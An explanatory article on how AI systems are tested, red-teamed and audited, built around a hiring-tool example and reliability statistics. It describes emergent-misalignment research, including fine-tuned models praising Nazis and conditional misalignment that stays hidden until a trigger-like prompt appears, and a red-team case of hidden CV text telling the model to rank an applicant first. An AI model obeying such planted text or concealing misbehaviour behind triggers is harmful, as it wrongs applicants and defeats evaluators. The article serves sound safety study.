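# Testing, red-teaming and auditing AI systems whose behaviour is hard to predict

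## Why are AI failures hard to foresee, and which tools look for them?

Testing, red-teaming and auditing are ways of finding out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves and how far people can rely on it. Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and scoring the outputs by a rule fixed beforehand. Red-teaming means searching, as an adversary would, for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Auditing means examining a system or its maker against a stated standard and reporting the result to someone who relies on it. Evaluation is the general term for all three. But *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, found that people use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably so often that the words risk losing their meaning.

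Evaluation matters most in high-stakes uses, where an error can kill people, harm their health, deprive them of liberty or livelihood, lose large sums of money, or be hard to undo. The European Union's AI Act has a similar "high-risk" category, which covers many systems in energy and water supply, policing, welfare, health care, school admissions and hiring (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

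A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools, memory and the setting in which people use it. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether by the public, by a client or inside the company that built it. In an invented example, a software vendor licenses a language model from an AI laboratory to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor writes instructions for scoring applications against a job description, adds a program that extracts text from CVs and a filter that removes dates of birth, and sells the package to a parcel-delivery company. The laboratory supplied only the model, but the system also includes the instructions, the text extractor, the filter and a recruiter who in practice reads only the top twenty names. A fault in any of these can cost an applicant the job, so the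 delivery company can't learn much about the tool from praise for the model.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

A programmer specifies a payroll program's behaviour line by line, so a colleague can read the code to find out why someone was paid twice. A language model that ranks applicants gets its rule from training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well on examples. People can only partly read the rule from those weights. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but they learn much of the model's behaviour afterwards, by running it. Repairs are uncertain for the same reason. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that a trained model mixes its data sources so thoroughly that engineers cannot isolate the effect of one improvement, and a change made in one place may affect the model's behaviour anywhere.

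The vendor cannot test every possible application. Even if each one could be reduced to thirty yes-or-no facts, there would be 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, different applications, and checking one per second would take 34 years. Real CVs are free text and allow vastly more. The same application can also get different results on two runs, because language models usually choose each next word by a weighted random draw.

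It is also hard to predict how people will use and respond to a system. The vendor may picture a recruiter who treats the ranking as one opinion among several, while the actual recruiter, with 400 applications and one afternoon to review them, rejects everyone ranked 21st or lower. Raji and colleagues describe this as a gap between the designers' mental model of a system and the users', and they cite research that found wide gaps of this kind in criminal justice and web journalism. Applicants also adapt once they learn what the tool rewards. After the vendor has run its tests, the laboratory may replace the model, the vendor may reword the instructions, and the delivery company may start hiring for jobs that did not exist before.

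### Easy questions and unreliable answers

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much of the variation remains in the strongest current models on questions that most people find easy. They assembled 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change names, word order or layout but keep the task. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its seed unaided, and individuals answered the final seeds correctly 90.8% of the time. They then ran 18 models six times on every prompt.

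The usual headline figure is the share of single tries that come out right, and the best five models reached 96% to 98%. Kelly and colleagues set beside it a stricter measure: the probability that a model gets all of sixteen runs right, four on each of the four prompts in a family. If a model answers prompt *j* correctly on *c<sub>j</sub>* of its six runs, its score for the family is

∏<sub>j=1..4</sub> C(*c<sub>j</sub>*, 4) / C(6, 4),

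where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs out of *c*. Six correct runs out of six give a factor of 1. Five out of six give 5/15, so a single slip in a family's 24 runs cuts its score to a third. On this measure the best five models averaged 85.8%, and models further down the ranking fell much faster than their single-try scores would suggest.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen runs |
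|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of the drop occurs because small error rates compound. A model that erred at random on 2.2% of runs would get sixteen in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that error rate but did far better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it failed nearly every time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. A single attempt exposes a constant failure if the tester thinks of the right prompt, but a prompt that fails intermittently can pass a test and later fail for a client.

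It is hard to think of a prompt that will expose a failure. A model's failure on one variant of a prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, which reviewers had checked all posed the same task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong runs out of 108, while the other three together produced 11. Models also tended to be less accurate in the categories where people were more accurate (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and the models had trouble counting objects, which people found easy.

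Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which some model in an earlier panel had failed, so the 86% does not estimate reliability in ordinary work. They also never asked people to answer all four variants several times, so there is no human figure to compare it with. The gap between being right once and being right every time is a more robust finding, and it should worry the buyer of a ranking tool because each applicant gets only one run.

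### Narrow training with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is a stranger failure than miscounting mugs, because training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour far outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe that set in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. None of the examples touched on politics or medicine, yet the fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code. A comparison model that the team trained on secure code did neither.

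The rate of misaligned answers depended on how the questions were chosen. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though it is still high for a model whose extra training consisted of Python code.

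Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the effect and also found it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Few people would have guessed that subtly wrong advice would do slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates well above Betley's. Models tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on prompts outside those fields.

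Schreiber and Goldstein are less alarmed. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve models they tested with downloadable weights showed it in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern, since all four of the large models it studied became less aligned after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training and found that the models usually learned the coding task before their behaviour outside it got worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. They therefore see the effect as an avoidable product of too much training.

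That is good evidence about prevention, but it helps less with foresight. The researchers found the safe stopping points by measuring misalignment at successive checkpoints, and a developer has to suspect a problem before doing that. The amount of bad data is also a poor guide to how misaligned a model will become. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced only 20%.

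Remedies can also hide the fault from the tests. Wang and colleagues reported that adding a few hundred harmless examples after the insecure code restored good behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of repair with up to 10,000 harmless examples. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data in some way, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. Diluting the bad data gave the same pattern. When trained on a mix that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when told to answer as a Python string. The team also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user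 was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

These models were trained in the laboratory on data chosen to do harm, so the percentages are not forecasts for commercial products. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that in real training, bad examples that slip in by accident are always diluted with good ones, and their own models looked clean when trained on such a mix. A vendor who fine-tunes a model on a client's old hiring decisions doesn't know what other behaviour may have changed or which phrases would trigger it.

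### Accountability when nobody foresaw the failure

When the ranking tool goes wrong, somebody should have to answer for it. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined this idea in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and much later writing on AI has adopted his definition. He was writing about the European Union and wanted a concept precise enough to show whether a given official or agency was accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

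Scholars disagreed about the last element, and some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He chose the milder word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but do secure redress, and forums that give rewards. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. On this view, transparency is not enough for accountability. A vendor that posts its test scores on a website has made them public, but no specific forum can summon it to explain them.

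*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the scheme to AI and sometimes treats the AI itself as the actor. Raji and colleagues had already argued against doing so, because algorithms are neither moral nor legal agents, while the organisations that build and deploy them can answer for them through their governance. Their position is more workable, since fining a ranking model would have no effect on it. Kun himself adds a "responsible party" to answer questions. His main worry is that AI companies hold more power than the people their systems affect and know far more about those systems, and this still applies when the organisation is the actor.

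Unpredictability makes every part of the relationship between an actor and its forum harder. If a tool ranks an applicant 212th, the vendor cannot explain why, at least not in the way the payroll programmer could. It can explain which tests it ran, what they found and why it went ahead with the sale. The forum then has to judge whether the vendor should have foreseen the failure. The defence that "nobody could have known" is sometimes true, but it suits the vendor even when it is false. Before 2025 it would have been a fair answer from a company whose coding assistant unexpectedly produced opinions about Nazis, but it is a poor answer now. Evaluation changes what an actor can plausibly claim not to have known, which is a large part of its value to a forum, apart from the faults it finds.

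It can be hard to decide who should face consequences when many people contributed to an outcome, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people handle a policy that an organisation's conduct can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility: hold the organisation liable as a body, let its highest official take the blame for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. All four assume a single organisation, but the hiring tool has passed through a laboratory, a vendor and a delivery company before the recruiter opens the list, and each of them can blame another.

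### Three examinations of one hiring tool

The vendor's testers start with 2,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already graded. Before running any tests, they write down that the tool must place at least nine in ten of the "strong" applicants in the top fifth of its list. Bogen recommends setting the acceptable range before the test, since people who choose a threshold afterwards tend to set it just below the score. The testers add 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, one male and one female, and count how often the tool ranks the two far apart. Kun traces the matched-pair idea to older studies of discrimination, in which two people who differed only in, say, ethnicity approached the same landlord. Because of Kelly's results, the testers run each application several times.

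If the tool passes, the vendor can claim that this version of the system met this rule on applications like these. Because the result is a number, others can reproduce it and compare it with a rival's. The claim does not cover applications unlike the sample, which might include those from people who trained abroad or served in the army. It also depends on the recruiters' grades. If the recruiters routinely gave lower grades to people with career breaks, a tool that copied them would score well, but the test would have low validity, which is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion drawn from it about real use. The test will also probably miss a failure that affects one application in 10,000, because it uses only 2,000.

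A red team looks for failures without a fixed list of tests. One member adds a line to a CV in white letters on a white background, invisible to a recruiter, that tells the model to rank this applicant first. Another uploads a crooked scan so that the text extractor returns fragments, and a third pastes the whole job advertisement into the CV to see whether that improves its ranking. If the white letters work, the team has shown with a single example that the system can fail in this way, and it can give the vendor the file. The vendor still doesn't know how many applicants will try the trick, or how the tool treats the honest majority. If the team finds nothing in a week, the vendor cannot easily tell whether the tool is robust or the team missed its flaws.

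Buyers of red-teaming tend to miss Bogen's distinction between exercises that look for harms nobody has thought of and exercises that check whether a particular safeguard holds. The first kind needs a broad mix of testers who can explore freely in realistic conditions. The second needs specialists and perhaps a strict protocol. A vendor who hires three security experts to attack the date-of-birth filter will learn about the filter, but should not tell clients that it has explored the tool's effects on older applicants.

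An auditor first needs a standard. Suppose the delivery company asks about the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice that Kun mentions as a score in AI audits. Under this rule, it is a warning sign if any group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. The auditor collects three months of real shortlists and finds that recruiters using the tool shortlisted 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 150 of 1,000 women (15%). The ratio is 0.75, below the required 0.8, so the tool fails the standard. If recruiters had shortlisted 170 women, the ratio would have been 0.85, and the auditor could have reported that the version examined met the standard over those three months.

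The company can act on such a report because it did not have to rely on the builder's own claims. But the value of meeting a standard depends on what the standard measures. A hiring tool that picked applicants at random would normally satisfy the four-fifths rule over a large enough pool, even though it would be useless for finding good candidates.

Testing, red-teaming and auditing overlap in practice. Auditors run tests, and Raji and colleagues include adversarial testing in their audit procedure. The distinctions are still useful when a vendor announces that its product has "passed an audit" and a client wants to know which standard it met and who audited it.

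### Who audits, and what the auditor examines

The vendor's own employees carry out an internal audit. In a client-commissioned audit, a vendor or delivery company pays an outside firm to do the work and usually sets the scope. An independent auditor chooses the questions and publishes the answers without needing the audited organisation's permission. Verma and colleagues give the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that examined COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in American courts, and reported bias against defendants of colour.

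Bogen judges an auditor's independence by who controls the choice of systems, the questions and the disclosure of findings, so an outside auditor is not necessarily independent. By that test, a consultancy whose client may withhold the report is only partly independent. Raji and colleagues observe that external auditors often see only a model's outputs and arrive after deployment, when the harm may already have happened, whereas internal auditors can look at training data and help stop a launch. But outsiders rarely get to read internal audits and do not much trust them, according to Verma and colleagues. There is also disagreement about how much an outside auditor must be allowed to see.

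Some auditors examine a tool's outputs, such as the rankings in the four-fifths case. Others examine the organisation, including who at the vendor approves changes to the instructions, whether anyone reads complaints from rejected applicants, and what happened after the last bad test result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes organisational audits for the leading AI companies, with outside assessors examining safety and security practices and reporting at graded levels of assurance. A careful vendor can still sell a biased tool, which an audit of the organisation could miss. An audit of outputs could find that a tool is decent this month but give no reason to expect that a careless vendor will ruin it with next month's update.

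### Inside an internal audit

In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, described how a company might audit its own AI product before launch. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, industries in which documentation is part of the product. Their procedure has five stages, each of which produces documents. They illustrated it with two invented products, a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

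In the scoping stage, the auditors hardly touch the system. They read the product requirements, confirm which principles the company has committed to, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment of the intended use. In the mapping stage that follows, they record who built which part, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineer's list of the ways a design could go wrong and what would follow. The list for the child-abuse tool includes false alarms, which may break up a family that could have recovered, and misses, which may leave a child injured or dead.

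In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors take an inventory of the system's documentation. They look for a "model card", which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a "datasheet", which records where the training data came from. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that nearly 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, which matters if the booth will be used at events with older guests, such as weddings. If documents are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them or may do so themselves.

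The auditors don't do most of their testing until the fourth stage. They take the worst items from the failure analysis, try to provoke them, and chart each risk by likelihood and severity. For the hiring tool, they would use the matched CVs and the white letters at this stage. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree a plan of repairs with the engineers. They also write a summary report and gather everything into a design history file, so that a later reader can reconstruct who decided what. Raji and colleagues imagine the photo booth going ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with customers opting in. The child-abuse tool may stall, or the company may cancel it.

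Raji and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the procedure. Internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and the audit can become reputation management. The procedure does not specify which products to audit or what results are good enough. If the smile detector works less well for older faces, for example, the procedure does not set how small the gap must be before launch. Raji and colleagues say that safety engineering usually has such a threshold and that ethics could develop one. For a forum in Bovens's sense, the design history file may be more useful than the audit's verdict because it records what the company knew and when.

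The remaining difficulty is that AI teams revise their products quickly and repeatedly, while the industries on which this procedure is based fix their requirements early and document each step. The test results describe the system's performance at the time of the audit, and the team may be shipping a different version by the time the summary report has circulated among managers.

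## What does a test without failures prove about rare failures?

Suppose the vendor freezes its hiring tool, so that clients get exactly the version it tested, and runs 3,000 applications through it without a serious error, such as ranking a strong applicant last because the text extractor scrambled the CV. This is the best possible result for a test of that size, yet the tool could still make many serious errors once it is on sale. The vendor wants to know the failure rate, which is the share of uses in a stated setting in which the system fails. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test without failures.

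### Three divided by the number of trials

If the tool fails on each application with probability *p*, it gets one application right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent applications in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. Testers usually draw the line at a probability of 5%, so they look for the *p* at which

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

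Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If a large job site adopted the tool and ranked a million applications a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures daily. To bound the rate at one in a million, the vendor would need about 3 million clean trials, and even then the tool could still fail once a day.

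| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be far lower or even zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical confidence of this kind measures how hard the test would have been for a bad system to pass. A tool with a failure rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 trials without a failure one time in twenty. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this tool's rate is below 0.1%. To say how probable it is that this tool is bad, the vendor also needs a prior estimate of how common bad tools are.

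A single failure in *n* trials raises the ceiling on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so one error among the 3,000 applications would raise it from 0.1% to 0.16%.

### Independence, real use and scoring

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from real use and that the scoring is reliable. Testers who are short of material often write variations of the same question, which can accidentally make the trials dependent. The 3,000 trials might consist of 100 questions with 30 rewordings each. If the system treats all rewordings of a question alike, the vendor has only 100 independent trials. The ceiling on the failure rate is then 3%, so a system used a million times a day could fail up to 30,000 times a day.

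Usually the rewordings will behave somewhat alike. Survey statisticians have a formula for such clusters, which can serve as a rough guide here. With *m* rewordings per question and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, *n* trials are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth 194 and the ceiling is 1.5%. Unfortunately, a test in which nothing failed provides no data for estimating ρ. The weak link between variants in *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that it can be well below 1, but no amount of rewording will expose a fault that affects only a kind of question missing from the original hundred.

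The requirement that trials come from real use is just as strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

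Scoring errors loosen the bound. If the checker notices only a fraction *d* of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so it rises from 0.1% to 0.2% when the checker catches half of them. The worst case is a failure that the checker cannot recognise at all, such as a plausible ranking that rests on a misread date, because then *d* is zero and a clean test proves nothing about that failure.

People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave several models 90 risky prompts, 100 times each, and projected the results to 100,000 uses. If only harmful answers count, Google's small Gemma model would produce 5,361 incidents and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1,262. If every failure to refuse also counts, the figures are 19,504 and 1,715. Counting gibberish as well leaves Gemma's figure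 unchanged but raises GPT-OSS's to 7,821. Gemma would therefore produce about four, eleven or two and a half times as many incidents as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, because aviation and nuclear power demand failure rates far below one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10<sup>−9</sup>. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for a single failure to 114 years, but they noted that the cost of such equipment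 rarely allows more than ten copies.

Even if the failure rate keeps falling steadily as programmers remove bugs, reaching a very low rate can require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for an experimental program whose probability of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. To meet the flight requirement at ten inputs per second, the program would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input. If the trend continued, it would reach that level after programmers removed the 23rd bug, but finding that bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

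Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging slows down so much. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and programmers remove them, so the remaining ones are both harder to find and less worth finding. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. After fixing an error, the vendor of the hiring tool therefore has to run the repaired version for a long time without failure to gain confidence in it, and cannot just discount the error and continue the earlier count.

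They also give a version of the bound that is easier to remember than 3/*n*. Suppose a system has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failure, and the observer had no prior opinion about its failure rate. Then the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>).

Setting *t* equal to *t*<sub>0</sub> gives one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of working for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see the system work for a billion hours without failure.

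The best-known application of the argument is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In the optimistic case, where the cars kill no one, they would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate), which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, estimating their rate to within 20% would mean waiting for 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

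Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough for them. Rarer events take more driving to test for, so it takes longer to prove that a safer car is safe.

Part of this problem does not apply to language models. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the flight standard after 1.3 years of testing. They dismissed this case because flight computers do not work like that, but a hiring tool does. Its vendor can also run thousands of copies in parallel, so three million trials are no longer unrealistic.

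Someone still has to judge three million answers. At a minute each, that would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and an automatic judge makes errors too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) anticipated this problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, when they returned to their argument two decades later. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the scoring now mattered more. They also complained that readers had credited them with fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that they had never proposed. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

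### What can carry the rest of the case

A safety assessment can use more than the test record. Zhao and colleagues answer Kalra and Paddock by adding what engineers have good reason to believe before a car reaches the road. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the car meets a goal of being at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues then assume the worst about everything this belief leaves open. They assume that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, with a death rate of ε per mile, and that a car that misses it is only just worse than the human rate *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to catch.

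The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and each mile without a death multiplies them by about *e*<sup>*p* − ε</sup>. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the number of miles required is

*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − ε),

or about 69 million, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The method does reduce the miles needed, but only because of the prior belief. By the same formula, engineers who start with 50% confidence need 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, and engineers who start with 95% need none. A manufacturer has an obvious interest in starting with high confidence. If deaths occurred during testing, the method required 10 to 20 times more miles in Zhao's examples.

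The belief therefore needs support from outside the road test. Zhao and colleagues would look for it in simulation and in simple safety monitors, which only bring the car to a safe stop and need not use machine learning. Engineers can verify such a monitor by conventional means, and they can use the record of similar parts to judge how often verification has proved right. A development method's past success is much weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

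Designers can also build systems that don't depend on extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidelines, operators may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks. Separate protection has to supply the rest of the safety margin. The hiring vendor could similarly add a rule that sends a CV to a recruiter whenever the extractor recovers fewer than 100 words. Testers can check that rule completely, which they cannot do with the model. A second language model would be a weaker safeguard, because programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

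Limiting how a tool is used can also make its failures fewer and easier to catch. A tool that ranks 500 applications a day at a failure rate of 0.1% fails once every two days on average, and a recruiter who reads every application before rejecting anyone may catch the failure. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) holds that a claim of dependability must be explicit, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure might help to support the claim that a tool is safe for ranking van drivers at one depot, with a recruiter reading every CV. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society could accept a less demanding target early in a system's life, provided that it treats this as a political decision about risk and doesn't overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

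### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail score doesn't record how close a model came to failing. Two models can each refuse 1,000 dangerous requests, even though one came close to answering several of them and the other never did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, uses such near misses to predict failures before they happen.

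Testers first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. They can estimate this by putting the same query to the model many times. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which takes far less computation.

Next they convert each probability *p* into a score,

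ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p* and spreads the tiny probabilities out. They rank the queries and keep the ten highest scores. For each of these, they note the fraction *S* of all queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of *S* falls in a straight line as the score rises. So they fit ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b* to the ten points, with *a* negative.

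They extend the line to make the forecast. In a deployment with *n* queries, the worst query should have about the score that one query in *n* reaches, so they set *S* to 1/*n*, solve for that score, and convert it back to a probability.

The risk can grow quickly with the number of queries. As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the line passes through a score of −2 at one query in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. These scores are elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%, so a tester who tried each query once would probably see nothing wrong. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so at one query in 100,000 the score is −0.5, a probability of 19%. Someone among the first 100,000 users would probably use a wording that elicits the behaviour about one time in five.

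Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each substance, forecast the worst query from a small sample, and compared the forecast with the worst query in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all settings, including samples as small as 100, it was that close in 72% of cases. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

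The direction of the errors matters for safety. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale word, which is closer to what a real user would see. In 75% of cases in that test, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

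Their longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. For a developer that has tested 1,000 queries, this reaches a million uses, or one day at the job site. They think the line would extend further, but checking would require millions or billions of queries. The forecast also depends entirely on the ten highest scores, so a different sample of queries can change it noticeably. Finally, they drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and attackers do so on purpose.

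### The same prompt ten thousand times

Near misses are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' training. They first took each model's most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
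|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was bad, so it is not a failure rate. It also depends heavily on the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would produce a figure of 63% even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's low result from the same judge suggests that false alarms are not the main explanation for the higher figures. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B looked about equally safe on one try, and the gap appeared only with repeated tries.

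Broadwater's accelerated prompt stress testing applies the same idea on a smaller scale. The name comes from electronics, where engineers heat or shake components to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater stresses a model by repeating each prompt many times and raising the "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Four models scored between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 on the 90 prompts when Broadwater ran each prompt three times, roughly as ordinary benchmarks do. With up to 100 runs per prompt, every model had fewer prompts without failures. The estimates stabilised after 20 to 50 runs.

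Broadwater multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of uses to get an expected number of incidents, and warns that repeated answers may not be independent. This matters because each model gave 9,000 answers at the lowest temperature, but to only 90 prompts, so the result is much stronger evidence about those prompts than about the next one a user will type. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

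### Estimating a rate too small to sample

Finding a failure rate of one in 10,000 by sampling a model directly takes around 10,000 answers to every question. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for the fact that the original would produce them less often. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely to come from the unsafe version than from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights estimates the original model's failure rate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 can be enough for a rate of one in 10,000. The tester needs access to the model's internals, which a vendor that rents its model from a laboratory usually lacks.

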